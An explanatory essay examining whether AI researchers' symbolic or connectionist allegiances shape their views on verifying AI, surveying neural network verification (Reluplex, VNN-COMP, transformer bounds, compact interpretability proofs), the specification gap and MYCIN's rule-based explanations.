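# Symbolic and Connectionist Allegiances and Safety Researchers' Views on Verifying AI

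## The two traditions of AI and what it means to verify a system

Symbolic AI and connectionism are two old research traditions in artificial intelligence (AI). In symbolic AI, people write symbols, rules and logic that a machine applies and other people can read. Connectionists build networks of simple units and set the strengths of the connections by training on data. Deep learning, the current form of connectionism, produced the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, disagree about whether anyone can verify that such models are safe. Some come from symbolic AI, some from connectionism and some from neither, which raises the question of whether their backgrounds influenced their views on verification.

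### An example of each tradition

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) describes symbolic AI as an attempt to model intelligence on the manipulation of symbols by formal rules, and connectionism as an attempt to model it on the brain, where signals pass through many neurons at once.

Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984, is one of the purest examples of symbolic AI. Lenat's team set out to write down common sense one statement at a time. Nicola Jones, in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), gives three examples: every daughter is somebody's child, people love their children, and seeing a loved one makes people smile. An inference engine, a program that applies rules of logic, can combine these statements to conclude that seeing your daughter would make you smile. Anyone who doubts the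 conclusion can trace it back to the weak statement, in this case that people love their children, which is not true of everyone. Cyc now holds more than 25 million axioms, so although a reader can check any one of them, they could hardly check them all together.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, tackled a similar problem in 1986 without writing any rules. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* describes a network that takes in a person and a relationship, such as "aunt", and has to produce the person who fits. Each unit adds up its inputs, weighted by the connection strengths, and turns the total x into an output y = 1/(1 + e^−x), a number between 0 and 1. Training compares each output y with the desired output d and computes the error E = ½ Σ(y − d)². Backpropagation then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each connection strength would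 reduce E. After many small adjustments, the network could answer questions that were not among its training examples. In training, the person in a test question had appeared only with other answers, never with the right one, so simple association would not have been enough. The network had to learn something about how family relationships fit together, and what it learned exists only as a set of connection strengths.

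This is no great obstacle to understanding a very small network. In the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* in 2025, Hinton noted that a tiny language model from 1985 was small enough for people to see which features it had learned and how they interacted. He regards today's language models as its descendants, but they are much larger. According to *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025), concepts in modern networks are spread opaquely across billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

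The two traditions have alternated in prominence. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of a neuron. John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and in the same year Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, an early reasoning program. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a machine that learned to classify images from 400 light sensors, drew wide attention at the end of the 1950s, but funding for networks collapsed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critique of it in 1969. Symbolic AI dominated the scientific literature from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, according to publication data in *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018). It peaked commercially with the expert systems of the 1980s. Backpropagation revived interest in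 networks from 1986, though the data and computing power they needed came later. In 2012 Hinton's student Alex Krizhevsky entered a network, AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition for labelling photographs. Its error rate was 15 percent, against 26 percent for the next best entry, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Networks were applied to machine translation from 2014, and today's language models are networks that learn by predicting words.

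### The probabilistic tradition

Some safety researchers fit neither camp. Stuart Russell, among the best-known computer scientists to take up AI safety, did much of his earlier research in another tradition, which represents knowledge as probabilities. Its central tool is the Bayesian network, which Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, developed in the 1980s.

A Bayesian network is a diagram. Each node stands for some fact about the world, each arrow for a direct influence, and a table of probabilities gives the strength of each influence. Pearl and Russell, in *Bayesian Networks*, use a wet pavement as their example. The season influences whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, rain and sprinkler both influence whether the pavement is wet, and wetness influences whether it is slippery. The probability of any complete state of affairs is then a product of local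 terms:

P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

If each variable has two values, a full table of every combination needs 31 independent numbers, while the network needs 11. Reasoning can run in either direction along the arrows. A wet pavement makes both rain and the sprinkler more likely, and learning that the sprinkler is on then makes rain less likely again. Pearl and Russell call this "explaining away" and point out that both rule-based systems and neural networks have trouble with it. The diagram can also show the effect of an intervention, such as turning the sprinkler on by hand. To find that effect, one deletes the arrow from season to sprinkler and recalculates, because the season no longer affects whether the sprinkler is on.

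Bayesian networks borrow from both of the older traditions. Pearl's early 1985 paper *Bayesian Networks* introduced them as a way to achieve the computational aims of connectionist models, with many simple processors passing messages to their neighbours. A program can also adjust the probabilities from data, much as training adjusts a neural network's connection strengths. But every node has a meaning that a person can state. *Between the Booms*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, contrasts systems trained on large datasets, whose weights have no documented correspondence to particular pieces of knowledge, with the kind of system Pearl imagined, which could support its output by pointing to a chain of meaningful relationships.

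Bayesian networks are also limited, because they work with a fixed list of variables. Russell's *Unifying Logic and Probability* (2015) illustrates this with the rules of chess. They take one page in first-order logic, which can describe objects and relations in general, but 100,000 pages in propositional logic, which has to name every case separately, as Bayesian networks do. Russell proposed combining first-order logic with probability, reasoning that the world is uncertain and contains objects. Someone with this background may well insist on an explicit, readable model of the world yet be comfortable with a conclusion that is only probable. This attitude to verification differs from both a logician's and that of someone who has spent a career training networks.

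### Four meanings of "verify"

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks a system against its specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Validation checks that the specification and the system suit the real need. People arguing about AI use "verify" more loosely, for at least four different activities. A question from the 2012 meeting where Krizhevsky presented AlexNet helps to separate them. A vision researcher later recalled to Cardon and colleagues that someone in the audience asked whether the models were invariant when the image moved, that is, whether the network would still output "dog" if the dog were a little further to the left.

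One way to answer is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. The specification might be that f(s(x)) = f(x) for every image x in an allowed set and every shift s of at most k pixels, where f is the function the network computes. A proof covers every allowed image, including ones nobody has taken, and a single counterexample refutes the claim. But a proof shows only that the network meets the specification. A network that labels every image "dog" would meet this one, so validation is needed too.

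Another way to verify a system is to inspect its internal workings. AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design in which copies of the same feature detector cover the whole image. Hinton explained in his 2018 Turing Lecture that the design relies on the idea that a feature useful in one place will probably be useful in another. Knowing this gives good reason to expect the network to cope with small shifts in an image, but doesn't guarantee that the final label never changes. Inspection has a long history in symbolic AI. Newell and Simon wrote in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976) that programs are not black boxes, because "we can open them up and look inside". They argued that nobody needs to build 100 copies of a theorem-proving program to show statistically that it fails, because looking at the program and running it a few times will reveal the flaw. Researchers in mechanistic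 interpretability try to do something comparable for trained networks by looking for the internal parts and steps that produce a network's behaviour.

A tester would shift some photographs and count how many labels change. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5 percent once p is larger than about 3/n. So 10,000 shifted photographs without a failure give fair confidence that the failure rate is below 0.03 percent. This holds only for photographs drawn in the same way as the ones in the test. Hinton described in the same lecture how a picture can be altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network changes its answer. An attacker who searches for such pictures is not drawing at random, so the calculation does not cover these attacks.

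The remaining activity is building a structured safety argument, which engineers call a safety case. It starts with a claim about a particular use, such as "this vehicle will not hit a pedestrian at low speed", breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. The case for this vehicle might include a proof that the brakes stop it in time once they receive a signal, test results for the network that detects pedestrians, an inspection of what that network responds to, and a second sensor in case the network fails. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, trace a similar habit to control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, whose practitioners in aerospace and elsewhere combined mathematical guarantees with physical redundancy. A safety case can support a conclusion that no single method could, but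 it has the weaknesses of every step it relies on. In this example, the whole argument may depend on how well the test photographs resemble real streets.

Two people who use "verify" in these different senses can mistakenly believe that they disagree about the facts. The witness whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed recalled in 2018 that many of the vision researchers in the room in 2012 thought you had to be able to explain why your system worked the way it did. In the same account, Li Fei-Fei, whose team had assembled ImageNet, asked Yann LeCun, another founder of deep learning, whether these networks really differed from the ones he had invented in the 1980s. He replied that they were exactly the same and had won all the competitions. Because this is one person's colourful recollection, it is better evidence of attitudes than of exact words. If two people in that room had been asked whether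 AlexNet could be verified, one who meant testing would have said yes and cited the error rate, while one who meant inspection would have said no and pointed to 650,000 artificial neurons whose roles nobody had written down. Both could accept every fact that the other cited. They really disagree only if they would still give different answers when using the word in the same sense, for instance if one thinks a proof of shift invariance is achievable and the other does not.

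### Three forms of allegiance

A researcher's allegiance is a lasting commitment to one tradition, visible in their training, published work and stated expectations. The traditions form recognisable groups. Cardon and colleagues used 27,656 publications that mention artificial intelligence to map which of the 100 most cited authors are cited together, and the map split into a symbolic cluster and a connectionist one. But a citation map cannot show what the members of a cluster are committed to, and there are at least three possibilities.

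A researcher's allegiance may be no more than a preference for a method. Dean and colleagues describe such a divide within AI safety, between people who want machines to learn human preferences using very large amounts of data and computation and people who would rather refine the theory of rational choice. Some researchers have hardly any such allegiance. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Scientific American, "I'm a magpie. I'll do anything that makes my robots better."

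It may also be a forecast about which method will produce powerful AI. Newell and Simon made one in 1976 with their physical symbol system hypothesis, that a machine for storing and transforming symbols "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". The word "necessary" makes this a bold claim, because it implies that anything with general intelligence will prove on analysis to be a symbol system. They called the hypothesis empirical and accepted that it could be false. The computer scientist Richard Sutton made roughly the opposite forecast in his 2019 essay "The bitter lesson", arguing that general methods that exploit data and computing power have repeatedly beaten systems with human knowledge built in.

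Or allegiance may be a standard for what counts as understanding. Hinton says that a leading vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his co-workers even though their system had beaten the best existing results. One reviewer did not dispute the results but complained that the paper revealed nothing about computer vision "because everything's learned". In the reviewer's view, a system that had learned everything from data taught people nothing about how vision works.

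A researcher's views on safety probably depend more on the combination of forecast and standard than on either one alone. Someone who expects trained networks to lead to powerful AI but counts only readable rules as understanding will expect powerful AI that nobody understands, and has reason to be alarmed. Someone with the same standard who expects networks to stall will find them just as opaque but much less frightening. A researcher who expects networks to succeed and regards good test results as sufficient may think the whole problem manageable. Whether symbolic researchers worry more about language models therefore depends on which form their allegiance takes.

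### Three explanations and what would support them

If views about verification do follow the traditions to some extent, there are three main explanations. More than one could be true, perhaps for different people.

The first explanation is that allegiance shaped the views. Dean and colleagues describe how this could happen, with newcomers absorbing a research community's concerns from the textbooks, advisors and journals that define them. If this is right, researchers who know the same results and mean the same thing by "verify" should still divide by tradition, and stay divided when new results come in. Double standards would be especially strong evidence. For example, a symbolic researcher might call a base of 25 million rules verifiable because each rule is readable, yet demand a complete proof for a network, or a connectionist might dismiss proof in general after seeing it fail for networks.

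Alternatively, the technical facts alone may explain researchers' views, whatever their allegiance. Perhaps networks are harder to prove things about than rules, and everyone competent can see it. In that case a researcher's verdict should depend on the system under discussion, not the researcher's background, and connectionists should be as ready as anyone to admit that it is hard to prove things about their networks. People on both sides should also change their minds when a new theorem or tool appears. Computer vision offers a partial precedent. By Hinton's account, the field's leaders saw the 2012 results, admitted that they had been wrong and switched to neural networks within a year. IEEE Spectrum likewise reports that almost everyone in the next year's ImageNet competition used them. But they changed methods because of evidence about accuracy, and a researcher could do that while still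 thinking that nobody understood why the networks worked.

The remaining explanation reverses cause and effect, so that people chose a tradition because of what they already thought about proof. The column in Communications of the ACM includes a recollection of a member of the AI group at Manchester University in 1994 whose philosophy training at Princeton had left him so committed to formal logic that he wanted "AI" to stand for "automated inference". His attachment to logic seems to have come before his work in AI. This explanation gains support if researchers held their views on proof before they entered the field, and if those who later changed traditions kept the same views. If people who joined a tradition by chance, for example because of which supervisor was available, ended up with its typical views, that would instead be evidence that allegiance influences views on proof.

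A quotation alone will rarely decide between the three explanations. In his lecture, Hinton recalled linguists who had mathematical theorems that nobody could learn a language without prior knowledge. His response was "beware of mathematicians bearing theorems". The remark could equally reflect the temperament that drew him to neural networks, a habit he acquired over decades of defending them, or a reasonable lesson from watching networks learn a good deal of grammar from data alone. To tell which, one would need to know what Hinton thought of such theorems before he had trained a network.

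## Theorems and tests: what can be proved about rules and about neural networks

Neural networks are not, in general, provably harder to verify than rules, which suggests that the technical facts alone do not explain what researchers believe about verification. The same theorem limits what anyone can check about unrestricted programs of both kinds, and checking a finite system of either kind can take exponentially long. The differences are practical and depend on a system's size, the operations it uses, and whether anyone can state exactly what it should do.

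### Rice's theorem and finite systems

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property of behaviour depends only on what a program does when it runs, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. One example is never printing the word "launch". The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as containing an if-then statement, which anyone can check by reading it.

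The proof relies on the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect checker for the "launch" property. To find out whether program A stops on input a, they could write a program B that runs A on a, discards whatever A prints, and then prints "launch". B prints the word only if A stops. Running the checker on B would therefore reveal whether A stops, which contradicts Turing's result, so no such checker can exist.

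This argument holds regardless of how people built the program. Rice's theorem applies to an inference engine that can go on deriving new facts forever and to a neural network that runs in a loop and reads and writes an unlimited memory, because both are general programs in Rice's sense. An AI agent with its own file store is roughly such a network.

It rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it still allows a proof about a particular program, and engineers can design a program with its proof in mind. It also allows a cautious checker that never approves an unsafe program but sometimes rejects a safe one. It does not apply to a system that has finitely many possible inputs and always stops, because in principle one could try every input.

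Many neural networks are finite in this way. In a feed-forward network, signals pass once from input to output, and the calculation ends after a fixed number of steps. The same is true of a language model that reads at most a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes probabilities for the next one. But a model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5000 possible inputs, far too many to try one by one. A set of rules with 300 yes-or-no conditions also has too many combinations of answers to try, about 2 × 10^90. Rice's theorem is therefore a poor reason to think that nobody can verify a neural network. The more relevant results concern how long the checking takes and whether there are shortcuts.

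### A two-unit network and a two-rule program

Much of the research on verifying networks concerns rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with 0, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Here is a network with two of them and one input x between −1 and 1:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

If x is positive, the first unit gives x and the second gives 0. If x is negative, the first gives 0 and the second gives −x. The network therefore computes |x|, which is x without its sign, and its output never exceeds 1. Suppose an engineer wants to prove the weaker claim that f(x) ≤ 1.5.

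The method that needs the least computation tracks the range of each quantity through the network. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives something between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim. The method does not account for the two units being unable to reach 1 together, since one needs x = 1 and the other x = −1. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" by overestimating this badly, although they work well in practice.

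Splitting the problem at x = 0 fixes it. When x is between 0 and 1, the first unit gives at most 1 and the second gives exactly 0, so the sum is at most 1. The other half works the same way, so the sum stays below 1.5 in both halves, which completes the proof.

A programmer could write the same function as two rules:

- If x ≥ 0, return x.
- If x < 0, return −x.

Verifying this program takes the same two calculations. The only difference is that the programmer states the cases in the code, whereas the network's verifier had to find them. Finding them is easy with two units, but in a large trained network nobody knows in advance which splits will help.

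The number of cases can grow very quickly for both rules and neural networks. A ReLU is undecided if its input could be either positive or negative across the network inputs being checked. Fixing every undecided unit as on or off turns the network into a linear function, which is easy to check. With n undecided units, there are up to 2ⁿ ways to do this. (The network above has four, but only two of them occur when x is not 0.) A program with n yes-or-no conditions likewise has up to 2ⁿ combinations of answers. A checker can take the rules one at a time if each condition affects a separate output, but it may have to consider a large share of the combinations if the property depends on how the rules interact. This is why Cyc's axioms are hard to verify together.

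### Why verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete

Clever methods can often avoid checking all 2ⁿ cases, but probably not always. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, where verifying means deciding whether a network has any input that meets given linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, such as an allowed input that leads to a forbidden output. A problem is in NP if a "yes" answer comes with evidence that one can check quickly. Here the evidence is the input itself, because anyone can run the network on it. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. Nobody has found a method that solves any of them quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

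To show that the problem is this hard, Katz and colleagues translated logical formulas into networks. They started from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. A single ReLU can then evaluate the clause:

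y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

If at least one of the three parts is true, their sum is at least 1, the ReLU gives 0 and y is 1. If all three are false, y is 0. The network adds up the y values for all m clauses, so it outputs m exactly when every clause is true. The network can therefore output m if and only if the formula has a solution.

The construction needs each input to be 0 or 1, but a network's inputs can be any numbers in a range. The condition printed in the paper does not ensure this, since an input of 0.5 also meets it. Requiring x − 2 × ReLU(x − 0.5) to be 0 fixes the problem, because for x between 0 and 1 this quantity is 0 only when x is 0 or 1.

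This proof does little to support the idea that networks are harder to verify than rules. It shows that networks are hard to verify because they can imitate logical formulas, which are already hard to check. Determining whether any combination of facts could lead a set of rules to a forbidden conclusion is hard for the same reason.

People who write rules can avoid this difficulty by using a simpler language. If no rule contains "not", extra facts can add conclusions but never remove them. If all the facts can be true together, one test with every fact set to true shows whether the rules can reach the forbidden conclusion. Symbolic AI as a whole does not share this advantage of simple rules.

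### How Reluplex works and what it proved

Katz and colleagues also built a solver, Reluplex, that often avoids the worst case. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. For each ReLU, it keeps one variable for the input and another for the output, and it temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function.

Their small worked example uses the equations of the |x| network above to determine whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. Every variable starts at 0. The output is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5. The output has to equal the sum of the two units, so the solver raises the number coming out of the first unit to 0.5. That unit now has 0 going in and 0.5 coming out, which is impossible for a ReLU, so the solver raises the number going in to 0.5 and then sets x to 0.5 to match. The second unit now receives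 −0.5 and gives 0, as a ReLU should. All the constraints now hold, so x = 0.5 is a solution.

The solver did not have to consider the on and off cases separately for every ReLU. In the main experiments, it split a ReLU into cases only after five attempts to repair it. Each split narrowed the possible values of other ReLUs, and the researchers often found that splitting about 10 percent of them determined whether the rest were on or off.

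They tested Reluplex on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The networks take up less than 3 megabytes and replaced a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs, while previous verification tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden units. It takes five inputs, including the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, ranging from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but testing cannot rule out errors on inputs between the tested ones.

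Two of the properties require that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks, taking about 8 hours of computing for one and 3.5 hours for the other. Another property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four. This took 1.5 million splits, a tiny fraction of the 2^300 possible combinations for even one network. In a different test, Reluplex found an input for which a network's advice conflicted with the lookup table, and the researchers planned to retrain that network.

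Reluplex rounds numbers to calculate faster, which leaves a small gap in these results. The researchers monitored the rounding errors but acknowledged that this does not strictly guarantee a correct answer.

### The verification competition

Since 2020, developers of verification tools have compared them in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool scores 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, listed 13 tools and 24 sets.

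The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent, finding proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for 1,182. It solved all 186 problems about the ACAS Xu networks, most of them in a few seconds. In 2017 Reluplex took more than two and a half hours per network for the property about distant, slower aircraft. The improvement comes partly from faster hardware and partly from better methods.

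The |x| network shows how the winner's main method works. Instead of giving each ReLU a fixed upper limit, α,β-CROWN puts a sloping line above it. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives:

f(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x terms cancel, and the proof succeeds without splitting. Unlike the simple ranges, the lines show how the units depend on the same input. When the lines are too loose, α,β-CROWN splits the problem into cases and tries again.

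The table shows the winner's results on some of the problem sets. "Refuted" means that it found a counterexample.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Advice and scores stay within stated limits | 139 proved and 47 refuted, of 186 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | Small changes to the pixels do not change the label | 127 proved and 33 refuted, of 200 |
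| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Changes to selected pixels do not change the label | 18 proved, of 18 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Small changes to the pixels do not change the label | None proved and 36 refuted, of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to the pixels do not change the label | 123 proved, of 200 |
| Logical formulas written as networks | 100–35,000 | The formula has no solution | 50 proved and 50 refuted, of 100 |

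A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, but some of its verification problems allow changes to only a single pixel, which leaves fewer units undecided. The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller, yet the winner could not settle 77 of their 200 problems.

The formulas in the last row are 3-SAT problems turned into networks, much as in the NP-completeness proof. Their author, who knew the answers in advance, included the formulas to catch faulty tools. One simple tool got 14 wrong. Across the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, including the winner, which gave one. A proof from one of these tools is therefore only as reliable as the tool's code. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

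Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, much as programmers can stick to simple rules, but such training makes the networks less accurate. One such network labelled 83.5 percent of a standard set of test photographs correctly. For 66 percent of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. When researchers trained similar networks to withstand changes of 8/255, accuracy fell to about 58 percent and the share with a proof to about 35 percent.

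### Transformers and language models

Today's language models are transformers, which are harder to verify than ordinary ReLU networks because of a step called attention. The model gives each token a score s and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … )

It then multiplies these weights by other numbers that also depend on the input. Fixing each ReLU as on or off leaves a linear function, but softmax can't be split into linear cases this way. The verifier has to rely on upper and lower bounds, which become looser with every layer. To tighten these bounds, *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) optimises the softmax step exactly, and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) uses ReLUs to refine the approximation.

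The competition shows how limited verification still is. Its vision transformers have only two or three layers because the proposers deliberately kept them small. The property allows each pixel to change by at most 1/255. The proposers also removed images that were easy to verify and those for which they could find a counterexample, so the winner's 123 out of 200 is a success rate on hard cases, not on typical images. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but Ladner and colleagues caution that this set may not expose faulty tools, and ACT gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere.

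For language models, some researchers now try to prove limits on how likely a behaviour is, rather than prove that it can never occur. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work on certifying transformers concentrated on small changes to the input, and that existing estimates of rare behaviour come without guarantees. The paper aims for guaranteed limits on the probability of unsafe output.

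Such a limit is possible in principle because a language model assigns a probability to each next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose someone lists the most likely answers to a prompt and finds that the safe ones have a total probability of 0.97. The probability of an unsafe answer is then at most 0.03, even if nobody has checked the remaining answers. This guarantee holds only for that prompt, and only if the person judged the listed answers correctly.

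Other researchers apply symbolic tools to neural networks. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) uses probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely a system is to satisfy a logical formula. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) looks for correspondences between transformers and weighted automata, which move between states along transitions with numerical weights. Computer scientists already know how to analyse these automata.

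None of these results proves that a chatbot is safe. Modern language models have billions of parameters, more than 10,000 times as many as the competition's vision transformers, and people want to know much more about them than whether a tiny change to the input changes the output. Researchers from either tradition can accept all of these results and still make different forecasts. One might point out that tools have gone from handling 20 hidden units to millions of parameters in about a decade, while another might reply that the properties being verified are still narrow and that the models that matter have grown even faster. The theorems do not settle which forecast is right, so allegiance could influence a researcher's judgement here.

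### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

A verifier that treats a network as a black box may have to check a huge number of inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding how a network works could shorten a proof about its performance. They trained 151 transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, from different random starting points to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92 percent. The researchers wanted to prove a minimum for a model's accuracy over all possible inputs, which is different from guaranteeing that the model never makes a mistake.

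The simplest proof is to run the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. This gives the exact accuracy and takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

The researchers then found that a model gives more attention to larger numbers, with the weight growing about 3.4 times for each step up, and copies the number with the most attention. The order of the numbers has little effect. They used the model's structure to prove that if it is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the inputs that mix them. Checking only the simple inputs takes about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every input, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3 percent.

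An even shorter proof relies more on the explanation. It replaces parts of the model with simplified versions and takes about 2^21 operations, but guarantees only 70.2 percent.

The guarantees get weaker even though the models are the same, because the explanation is incomplete and the researchers had to assume the worst about everything it leaves out. The leftover errors in each part are small, but their worst possible combination can be orders of magnitude larger than the error that actually occurs. In some versions of the proof, the guaranteed accuracy was close to zero. Gross and colleagues call this problem "compounding structureless errors" and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the noise in a network doesn't build up. This would be a serious obstacle for large models, which have many layers in which errors can accumulate. The researchers suggest that it may be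 necessary to settle for arguments about what typically happens instead of worst-case proofs.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later studies that use the method, Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). It also treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a better explanation of a network should give a stronger guarantee or a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues found some evidence for this. Among proofs of the same length, models that fitted the explanation more closely had stronger guarantees. Inspection and formal proof help each other here, so a researcher who cares mainly about proof has a good reason to study the insides of networks.

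### The specification gap

Every proof described so far needs a property that someone has written down exactly. ACAS Xu is a favourable case because its inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, so an engineer can state directly what should happen at a given distance. Even so, the first specification can be wrong. One property required that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scored advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, whatever it was.

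Properties are much harder to specify for photographs, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a car. Most of the image properties in the competition therefore require only that the label stay the same near a particular photograph. One set of problems gets around this by adding a network that generates a picture of a car at a requested distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the property is that the two distances nearly agree. This lets a tool check a property about the distance to the car, but the proof covers only pictures that the first network can generate, and these may differ from what a real camera would capture.

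Of the competition's problems, a set called safeNLP comes closest to chatbot safety. It concerns small classifiers that sort sentences, for example to help stop a chatbot from giving harmful medical advice. Its builders took a sentence and produced variants with the same meaning by adding typing errors, swapping words and having a language model rephrase it. Another learned model turned each variant into 30 numbers, which can be treated as a point in 30-dimensional space. The builders then drew the smallest box around these points. The property to prove is that the classifier gives the correct label everywhere in the box.

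α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples, but it is not obvious what either result means for real sentences. A proof does not cover a rephrasing that falls outside the box. A counterexample might be a point that corresponds to no sentence at all, or to one with a different meaning. And the model that turns sentences into numbers is not part of the proof. The tool did everything that anyone asked of it, and the doubt is about whether the box captures what people mean by a harmful request.

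Writing the system as rules would not remove this doubt. Suppose the developers of a rule-based medical program want it to do no harm. They might require that it never recommend a drug on the patient's list of drugs to avoid. This requirement is precise, and they may well be able to prove that the program meets it. But the list could be incomplete, withholding a treatment can also do harm, and chemotherapy is often the right choice even though it harms patients. The developers could add a clause for each of these problems and would soon find others. There is no agreed formal statement of "do no harm", for rules or for networks.

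One practical advantage of rules is that developers can state the property using the program's existing symbols for patients and drugs. If a language model gives the advice in prose, someone first has to define which text counts as recommending a drug, and in practice they may have to leave that judgement to another learned model. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI want to combine a model of the world with a safety specification and a proof, so they need an acceptable specification for either kind of system.

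## The historical record: checking expert systems and certifying neural networks

The builders of the best-known expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s could read every rule in them, but they did not think the systems' advice could be proved correct, and they relied mainly on tests. During the same years, computer scientists who worked only with ordinary, explicit code argued bitterly about whether a proof could show that a program was safe to run. Opinions about verification in this period did not split neatly between symbolic AI and connectionism.

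### How MYCIN displayed its reasoning

A group at Stanford University developed the program MYCIN in the 1970s to help physicians choose antibiotics for serious infections. It had 450 rules and about 1,000 further facts in tables, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the group's 1984 book. Under a typical rule, if a bacterium is round and tests negative on the gram stain (a standard dye test), there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

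The program worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it looked up every rule that could conclude something about the organism's identity, then checked whether each rule's conditions held, often by applying other rules. When it needed a fact that no rule could supply, it prompted the physician for it.

The physician could reply with a question. In an example from Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN displays the rule it is trying to apply. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen, so if the infection did not come from the hospital, the organism probably belongs to a family called Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY displays the rule that uses the family to identify the organism.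 HOW shows where MYCIN got a fact it has already established. For the organism's ability to live with or without oxygen, the source is rule 27, and for the dye test result, it is the physician's own answer to question 11.

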